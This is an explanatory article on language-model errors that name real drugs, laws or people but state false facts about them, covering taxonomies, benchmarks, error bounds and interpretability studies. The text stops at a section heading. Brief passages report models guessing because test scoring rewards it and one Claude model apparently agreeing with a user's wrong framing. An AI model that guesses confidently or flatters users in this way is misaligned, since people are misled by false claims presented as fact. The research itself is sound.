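# Factual errors in language models: right names, wrong claims, and why they escape notice

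## What it means for the name to be right and the claim wrong

Some of what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write is false. Often the model names a real drug, law, court case or person and then says something untrue about it. This is a *correct-entity error*, where an *entity* is any particular thing that has a name. The better-known failure is *fabrication*, in which the model names something that does not exist, such as an invented court case.

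Suppose someone asks a model where American copyright law deals with fair use, and the model answers "section 106 of the Copyright Act". That section exists, but it lists the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Fair use is in section 107. Or suppose a patient asks about two medicines, and the model answers that the antibiotic rifampicin strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. Both drugs exist and they do interact, but rifampicin weakens warfarin's effect by speeding up its breakdown in the liver. The patient is therefore at risk of a clot, not the bleeding that the answer would lead them to expect. Checking that the Act and the drugs exist would not reveal either mistake.

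### The parts of a claim

A factual sentence has several parts, and each can go wrong while the others stay right. Here is a true sentence about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law:

> Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

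The entities are the GDPR, the company and the authority. The *relation*, "must report a breach to", joins the company to the authority and has a direction. The *value* is 72 hours. The *condition* is everything after "unless". The *locator*, Article 33, is the part of the reference that shows where to look. Changing one part at a time gives six different errors.

| Part changed | The altered claim | Kind of error |
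|---|---|---|
| Value | The company must report within 24 hours | Wrong value |
| Relation | The company must get the authority's approval for its response within 72 hours | Swapped relation |
| Direction | The authority must report the breach to the company | Reversal |
| Condition | The company must report every breach | Dropped condition |
| Locator | The duty is in Article 34 (which is about telling the people affected) | Wrong locator |
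| Entity credited | The duty comes from the EU's Digital Services Act | Credit to the wrong source |

None of the six contains an invented name. The rifampicin answer is also a reversal, since it names the right two drugs but gets the direction of the effect backwards. A dropped condition is perhaps the hardest error to spot, because every word left in the sentence also appears in the true version.

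The line between this kind of error and fabrication is not always clear. The GDPR has 99 articles, so a model that cites Article 134 has named a real law but an article that doesn't exist. Whether that counts as a wrong locator or a small fabrication depends on whether one checks for the law or for the specific article.

*FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual database of facts, provides some evidence on which parts of an answer fail. It includes a test of 2,000 plain questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?". Most of the wrong answers were near misses rather than inventions. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused the right entity with a related or similarly named one, 28% gave the wrong date (such as a year of death for a year of birth), and 24% gave a wrong number in the right unit. The remaining 14% were values with no clear source of confusion. A quarter of the questions asked about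 times and dates, so these shares partly reflect the mix of questions.

### Two different checks

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of each failure. In the first, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope is real, but the claim is false because earlier images exist. The second example is a claim that hunters wiped out "the Parisian Tiger" in 1885, when no such animal ever lived.

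An *existence check*, which means looking up whether the named thing is real, immediately detects the error about the tiger but not the one about the telescope. The check uses only the name, which is right in a correct-entity error, so the true sentence and the false one give the same result, even with a bigger database or a faster search. Finding the error requires a *support check*, which means reading a source to see whether it supports the claim.

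Existence checks are simple enough to automate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an 83-line tool that checks web addresses. It requests the page and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An address with neither probably never existed. When three models could call this tool while answering, the share of dead links in their answers fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. But the tool accepts any page that loads, whatever its content, and Rao and colleagues left quotations that do not appear on the cited page to a separate study.

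In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Outside programming, they told the models to cite sources, then checked whether each claim's reference was real and correctly described, and whether it supported the content. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passed the first check, but the content failed the second because the SimpleQA paper says nearly the opposite: it requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed the error.

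Web search helped the models much more with references than with content. On research questions, failed references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, while content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, failed references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search on, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and 22% of Opus 4.5's cited a real source that did not support them. These minimums come from subtracting the rate of failed references from the rate of content failures. Both models now have stronger successors, so the rates are dated. An unsupported claim may also be true but absent from the source cited for it.

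Checking whether a source supports a claim takes far more work than checking the reference itself. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to extract and judge some 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first. The study's automatic judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of verdicts about references and 87.9% of verdicts about content.

### Why a false sentence reads as well as a true one

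A model that answers from what it learned in training, with no documents supplied, is working *closed-book*. It does not look up a record of the drug or the statute. It produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

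P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Initial training shows a language model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model so that the tokens that came next become more probable. Cossio points out that factual accuracy is not an explicit goal of this process. Accuracy is a by-product that appears when the true continuation is also the probable one.

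In the sentence "Rifampicin ___ the effect of warfarin", grammar calls for a verb, and the subject matter narrows the options to "reduces", "increases" and a few others. A model that has learned how pharmacologists write will reliably get that far, but either verb gives an idiomatic sentence, and choosing between them takes one specific fact. The basic training objective gives the verb no more weight than any other token, such as the full stop. Later stages of training reward correct answers to some extent, but the model still writes in the same way, and once it has wrongly picked "increases", it will continue with text that fits, such as a warning about bleeding.

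Fluency is therefore no evidence that a claim is true, because current models write nearly everything fluently, including false claims. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* when they refuse to define the model's errors by how plausible the text sounds, writing that surface plausibility "draws no useful boundary".

Researchers who grade generated text have to deliberately separate fluency from faithfulness to the source data. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models turn small sets of data into sentences, and had other models score each quality separately. They instructed the fluency judge to give full marks to a Czech sentence meaning "Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia". Text can also be faithful but clumsy. In Upper Sorbian, a language with around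 25,000 speakers, the largest models scored 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency.

### Where the error falls in existing classifications

Few of the many classifications of model errors have a separate class for the correct-entity error. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) sort errors into eleven types, four of which concern facts about the world, and train a detector to find and label each type.

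| Type in *HAD* | What goes wrong | Is the named thing real? | Share the detector found and labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | One single fact is wrong | Yes | 32% |
| Factual inference error | Several facts are confused or incomplete: mixed-up people or periods, a missing condition, cause and effect in the wrong order | Yes | 17% |
| Fabricated entity | The text introduces a thing that does not exist | No | 74% |
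| Fictional attribution | The text makes up information about a real thing, which sources cannot directly confirm or refute | Yes | 55% |

Correct-entity errors fall into three of the four rows. A wrong value is a recall error. *HAD* gives the example of answering "Barcelona" when asked where the footballer Lionel Messi plays now, which was correct for years but no longer is. A dropped condition is an inference error. A reversal is a recall error if it flips a single fact, and an inference error if it mixes up a chain of causes. Fictional attribution is harder to classify, since a made-up detail about a real person may be impossible to disprove.

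The division is worth making because, as the last column shows, the detector did worst on the two types that attach a plainly wrong fact to a real thing. It mostly passed these errors as correct. When Xu and colleagues gave it Wikipedia passages, its score for fabricated entities rose from 81 to 98 out of 100 (the score combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are right). For inference errors the score rose from 27 to 52, and for recall errors only from 36 to 38. These figures come from one fairly small model and from 54 to 74 test items per type, most of them errors that another model had planted, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the gap between types is wide enough to take seriously.

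Kochelka and colleagues use finer labels, which match the parts of a claim more closely. Their data came as triples of subject, relation and object, so they could record which element had changed:

- *Reversed relation.* The data said that Ferdinand d'Este voices a character called Rákosníček. The model made Rákosníček the voice of Ferdinand d'Este.
- *Incorrect relation.* The data gave a man's field as neurology. The model called him a neurologist, which may well be true but is a different claim.
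- *Incorrect entity.* The data said that Slovakia has 15 ministries. The model wrote that Slovenia has 15.

The word "correct" in "correct-entity error" needs care, as the Slovenian sentence shows. The model gave a number for Slovakia but named Slovenia. A reader sees only a real country and a number, so the problem for them is the same as if the country were right and the number wrong.

These labels record departures from the data supplied, and some of that data was deliberately false. When one model was told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, it wrote 1620, which is the correct year but still counts as an error in the study. Models also sometimes reversed the relation in a triple, even when given the right one. The study's main judge marked reversed relations in under 1% of the largest models' outputs and in up to 2.9% of the smallest models'.

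The same study comes closest to testing whether models can tell the two kinds of falsehood apart. The researchers asked nine models to sort sets of triples into three groups: those that were true, those that included something false about real things, and those about things that do not exist. Guessing would score about 33%, and the best model scored 54%. One small model labeled 94% of the sets true, when only 36% were. The task was hard because the facts were obscure Czech and Slovak ones. But the false versions came from random swaps and were often absurd, so more natural errors might be even harder to detect.

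*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test for software that marks unsupported passages, sorts the passages that such software missed. One group holds claims whose strength, scope or certainty has shifted, and many claims that drop a condition would belong there. Another holds plausible content attached to the wrong source or entity. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with questions about scholarly literature, uses the single phrase "misattributed or fabricated citations". These are separate problems for anyone checking references, because checking that a cited work exists catches fabricated citations but not misattributed ones.

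### What "hallucination" means

Most of this research calls such errors *hallucinations*, but researchers disagree on what the word covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As chatbots spread, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. These senses can conflict. Suppose a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination by the summarisation standard, because the passage does not support it, but a good answer by the standard of general knowledge.

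Liu and colleagues propose to settle this by making the standard explicit. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated *reference world* (a document, a database, the real world) and a stated rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. This definition suits correct-entity errors because it applies to individual claims. Their example is the statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize.

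Fan and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output supported by neither the model's training nor the documents it was given. This excludes errors in reasoning and false claims the model learned from outdated or skewed training data. The definition makes sense for someone studying how models work, but it is less useful to a patient who gets wrong information about a drug interaction, because the information is equally wrong whatever caused the error.

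Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so a wrong answer of "section 106" is a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, but maybe section 106" is not. Their main reason is that a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. They divide confident errors by whether rephrasing the question ever produces the right answer. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Some researchers would drop the word altogether. In an earlier survey, 40% preferred "fabrication", which would be a poor name for errors about things that exist.

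Here, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Like Kim and colleagues' definition, this one excludes openly uncertain answers. A statement counts as false if it is wrong about the real world, whatever the training data contained. Correct-entity errors and fabrications are two kinds of hallucination. Many of the available figures count something slightly different, most often claims that a cited source doesn't support, and some of those claims may be true.

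## How a model recalls the right name and the wrong fact

A name usually appears in training text far more often than any single fact about it. Thousands of documents may mention a judge, while only one, an obituary, gives her date of birth and none records her first case as a lawyer. A model trained on those documents learns to spell her name and to write about judges in the right style, but it learns little or nothing about her date of birth.

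### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this imbalance to derive a lower limit on the error rate. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

Birthdays are a good example for this argument because they follow no pattern. A model can apply a few spelling rules to millions of new sentences, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If it never saw the date, it can only guess among 365 days.

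The proof relies on an easier task, sorting statements into true and false ones. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability, and we can label a statement true when its probability passes a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at sorting. On birthdays it has never seen, a model sorts no better than chance and gets half of the cases wrong. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so nearly every date it writes for those people will be false.

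The next step is to estimate how often a question will concern an unseen fact. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text shows how many more facts the text must have missed. This gives the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

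error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 0.015. If δ is zero, the model will get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. This bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also prove that some method would get at most 20.1% wrong on the same data. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be negative, so it would not rule out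 any error rate.

The number of facts seen once in training only helps estimate how many were never seen. A model with a perfect memory would get all the facts it saw once right, but it would still make errors about people whose birthdays it never saw.

The bound rests on strong assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, so real error rates should be higher.
- Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
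- People come up in the questions as often as they come up in the training text.
- The model is *calibrated*, which here means that δ is small. Initial training pushes δ down, because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in the text.

The last assumption matters most. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated, because "I don't know" seldom appears in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to the common view. A system that answered from a database and a calculator, and declined all other questions, would not hallucinate. Their bound applies to a *base model*, one that has had only its initial training, and need not hold after later training.

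The bound also explains little about errors on facts that many documents repeat. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong. Coverage of drug facts is uneven, but the fact that rifampicin weakens warfarin appears in many texts, so a model's reversal of it needs another explanation.

### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train a base model further to follow instructions and answer well, and they could also teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial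 credit.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version for the journal *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier. o4-mini answers almost all of the questions and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. But o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the figure that developers usually publish.

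They also used SimpleQA to test four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a precaution, they had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who went by the score would have dropped it. When the question stated the penalty for an error, the precaution improved every model's score. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

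These results show that the incentive to guess exists and that strong models guessed too readily even when told the penalty for a mistake, but not how much of the guessing came from the tests. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which trains models and chooses which ones to release, but they offer no measurements from that process. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations but says they encourage guessing.

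### The steps of recall

Neither the bound nor the incentive predicts which wrong answer a model will give. Researchers have looked inside models for what determines it. Their best evidence comes from *interventions*, in which they change something inside a model and see whether the output changes. A correlation is weaker evidence because it only shows that two measurements rise and fall together.

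A model turns each token of its input into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from one token's vector to another's, and *feed-forward blocks* add associations learned in training to each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

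Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed a fact through this machinery in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", to which the answer is "Apple". They blocked one path at a time and found three steps:

1. *The name gathers associations.* In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add related information to the vector of the name's last token. In GPT-2 the vector for "Iron Man" came to favour words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". With the early feed-forward blocks switched off, the share of related words among the vector's top 50 fell by about 88%.
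2. *The relation arrives.* Attention heads carry "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear. Blocking this path cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. *The value comes out.* In the middle and upper layers, attention heads pick one association out of the name's vector and copy it to the last token. Blocking this path cut the probability by up to 60%.

In the name's vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the vocabulary, but after the third step, extraction, it ranked first. Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the answer this way in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts.

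Both models are small by today's standards. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, about 1,200 for each, so their interventions show how a model retrieves a correct value. A wrong value might appear because the first step never added the right one, or because the third step selected a similar one instead, but the experiments tested neither possibility.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, give a more detailed account of the last step, based mostly on Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each attention head added to the score of each possible answer. Some heads attend to the name and promote facts about it whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, whatever the name is. For a question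 about a capital, they promote many cities. Some heads do both, and the feed-forward blocks also promote answers of the right type. The right answer scores highest because it is the one supported by both the name and the relation.

The table uses invented numbers to show how such a sum could go wrong. The question is which country a building is in, and the correct answer is Italy.

| Candidate answer | Support from "country" | Support from a famous name | Total | Support from an obscure name | Total |
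|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 3.0 | **5.0** | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Rome | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spain | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | **2.5** |

For the famous building, the model strongly favors Italy. For the obscure one, the name adds too little support for Italy to outweigh a slight general preference for Spain, so the model answers with a real but wrong country. A name can also strongly support the wrong fact. The model could then give a year of death instead of a year of birth, one of the near misses in the FactNet test.

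This account fits those errors well, but it is an extrapolation. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, which left out the failures. They also didn't study verbs such as "raises" and "lowers", so applying the account to reversals is a further guess.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

When every answer has weak support, a model could decline to answer. Whether it does depends partly on whether it recognises the name.

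Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's vectors into components, called *features*, that people can often interpret. One feature responded to known names of all four types, and another to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

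Interventions showed that these features affect the answer:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model made refusals much rarer.
- Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case the model had declined to discuss Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and now made up an answer.

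The features also affect recall itself. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the attention heads that extract facts attended less to the name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

This arrangement can fail because it responds to the name, while the question is about a particular fact. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two right answers about it. A model can therefore recognise a player and give his team and height correctly, yet be unable to recall where he was born.

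Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, found a similar arrangement and a real error it caused. In that model, features that represent "can't answer" are active by default in any chat, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

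The researchers then asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper, but one by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model refused to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

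This is a correct-entity error caught in the making, since only the claim that joins Karpathy to the paper is false.

The explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural signals, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The Karpathy case is also a single example.

Later training can widen the gap between what a model has learned and when it declines to answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family whether they could answer a question. To find which layers most affected the yes-or-no reply, they scrambled the name in the question, then restored the original vectors one layer at a time. The reply recovered most when they restored vectors about two thirds of the way through the model. Earlier research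 had located stored facts about one third of the way through, but in different models, so the comparison is loose.

Fu and colleagues then trained six Qwen models and one Llama model on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six of them the yes-or-no reply became a worse guide to whether the answer would be right. The worst case was the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the score for its replies fell from 0.74 to 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models now said "no" to questions they could answer. The larger Qwen models leaned the other way and said "yes" to questions they got wrong. Extra training on the judgement itself repaired the damage. A company that updates a model's knowledge without this extra step may therefore make the model both better informed and worse at declining. (Some software tries to read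 such internal signals to flag doubtful answers, which a later section covers.)

### Where the wrong value comes from

Models can invent a value more easily for some questions than for others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that this depends on how the model represents the relation in the question. In a *linear* relation, such as the country of a landmark, one simple rule turns the vector of almost any name into something close to the vector of the right value. For other relations, such as a person's father, no simple rule works well and the model has to learn each case separately. They propose that the simple rule also returns a plausible value for a name the model knows nothing about.

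To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues took real pairs of names and values for each relation and fitted the best rule of this form to three quarters of them:

ô = W s + b

Here s is the vector of the name, W and b are the numbers to be fitted, and ô is the predicted vector of the value. On the remaining quarter they checked how much closer the rule came to the true value's vector, o, than the name's own vector did:

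Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a high Δcos means the rule helps a lot. In Lu and colleagues' examples, a landmark's country scored 0.94, a star's constellation 0.92 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

The researchers then built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up things, with 200 for each of 15 relations. One asks which country Tedoso Hall is in. The model should decline to answer, and any definite answer, such as "United States", counts as a hallucination. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hallucinated more often on the more linear relations. The correlations between linearity and hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.90 and 0.58.

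Made-up names test fabrication more than correct-entity errors, but Lu and colleagues also asked about real ones. For these, the more linear the relation, the larger the share of wrong answers that were real things of the right type, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.82. One model wrongly gave Nike, a real company that makes products, as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting from Minolta. For the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model gave "Salomon Menuhin", a name that no publicly known person has.

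If this pattern holds more widely, existence checks will work worst on linear relations. A search for "Salomon Menuhin" finds nobody, which reveals the error, but a search for Nike finds a real company, so the check misses the error.

Lu and colleagues state that these findings are correlational. Their fifteen relations give only fifteen data points, and the relations also differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in training text and how many answers are common. When the models answered questions about real things, they were right more often on linear relations. Linear structure may help a model recall facts it has learned but also lead it to wrong answers when it hasn't learned the fact.

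#### Popular answers

A model that reliably answers with the right kind of thing, such as a country or a film director, still has to choose a particular one. It may favour the one it has seen most often. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They estimated each answer's popularity from the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages that link to it. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mentioned both the answer and the name in the question.

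Between 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one, depending on the type of question. Between 20% and 40% appeared alongside the name more often than the right answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director.

These shares sound more impressive than they are. If popularity played no part, one might expect the wrong answer to be the more popular one about half the time. The typical figures differ a lot between topics:

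| Question | Median popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT missed it | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a basketball player | 75 | 186 |

ChatGPT had learned little about birthplaces and kept naming the same big cities, but when it named the wrong film director, that director was usually less famous than the right one. Popularity therefore seems to matter most when the model has learned almost nothing about the subject. Ni and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which is very old by now, and used Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data they could not see.

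They also found that when ChatGPT named the wrong performer of a song, it gave the answer a higher probability the more often the performer and the song appeared in the same documents (a correlation of 0.66). There was almost no such correlation for birthplaces. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation for films and songs was as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

#### Overshadowing

A more specific theory is that a common fact can block a rarer one that the model has also seen. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this *overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In one example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" is so strongly associated with the country's leader that "singer" loses its influence on the answer, so the model in effect drops a condition that the question stated.

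To test the theory, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial text in which they controlled how often everything appeared. They used pairs of statements with most of their wording in common, on the pattern of "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". They made one member of each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Then they measured how often the model completed the rare statement with the common ending, relative to how often it completed the common statement correctly. This relative error rate, R, followed a simple law:

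R = α log(P/P₀)

P is how many times more common the popular statement is, and α and P₀ are constants determined by experiment. Because of the logarithm, raising P from 5 to 10 adds as much error as raising it from 50 to 100. R also rose when the two statements shared more wording and when the model was larger.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Zhang and colleagues changed the training text and the errors followed. Every statement in that text was correct, so false training data cannot be the cause. But the main experiments used strings of random tokens, and real facts come with context that helps to tell them apart. The finding about size also may not hold in practice, because it compares models trained on the same unbalanced text, whereas larger models usually train on more text and see rare facts more often.

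#### Facts that the model has but does not use

Models make some errors even though they can state every fact they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates. For each question, the researchers separately asked about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. In one Claude setting, the model got both facts right for 76% of the questions but chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. At most 5.5% of its errors came from knowing neither fact.

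Missing facts therefore explain only a small part of the problem for these questions. This is consistent with the bound of Kalai and colleagues, which is a minimum and allows for other causes. It also means that a model can answer a direct question about a fact correctly and still get the fact wrong in a longer answer that depends on it.

### Rival memories in recent Claude models

Most of the models described so far are small or out of date. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg informally tested newer Claude models, spending about $50 on some 2,250 questions. The main result rests on one question about a sitcom, but the test shows in unusual detail how a model can produce a wrong version of a fact instead of the right one.

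In an episode of *Seinfeld*, Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. A model that relies on what usually happens in the show would say George took the test. shubhamg sent each model a badly typed message that correctly said Jerry had the secret, and counted how often the model wrongly "corrected" it.

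| Model | Wrong when asked a clear, direct question | Wrongly corrected the badly typed message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (it always declined) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

Opus 4.8 almost always gave the right answer to a clear question, so it had the fact. With the messy message, it gave the false George version 63% of the time and changed the rest of the scene to match, using only names from the show. It gave George a girlfriend called Gwen, who dates Jerry in a different episode, and it gave George's best-known line to Jerry.

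Asking a question in only one way can give a misleading picture of what a model knows. Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong character every time it was asked directly. It never corrected the messy message, probably because it was agreeing with the user rather than because it knew the answer.

The effect seems narrow. Messy wording raised the error rate on the *Seinfeld* question from 1 in 8 to 5 in 8, but five better-known facts produced no errors with either wording. Fifteen new questions about fiction produced only one clear failure. shubhamg also tried questions about real people because of Brian Hood, an Australian who exposed a bribery scandal. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the people convicted for it. None of the Claude models swapped the roles of real people in this way, but some treated true statements about documented events as doubtful when they came from the user.

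The grading was a weak point. The first method searched each answer for names and produced about ten false findings, so shubhamg had the answers read in full instead, mostly by Claude models, with some checks by hand. The explanation is less certain than the counts. shubhamg thinks the models give the George version because people retell it more often or because it suits his character better. That would be a case of overshadowing, but shubhamg could not inspect the training text or the inside of the models. Nobody intervened on these newer models, as researchers did with Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so for them the theory rests on the pattern of their answers.

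## Real drugs with wrong or reversed claims

Facts about drug interactions are easy to confuse with one another. An *inducer* speeds up the breakdown of another drug and so lowers its level in the blood, while an *inhibitor* slows the breakdown and raises the level. Warnings about the two use nearly the same words, and the official label of a single medicine may contain both kinds.

### One interaction in full

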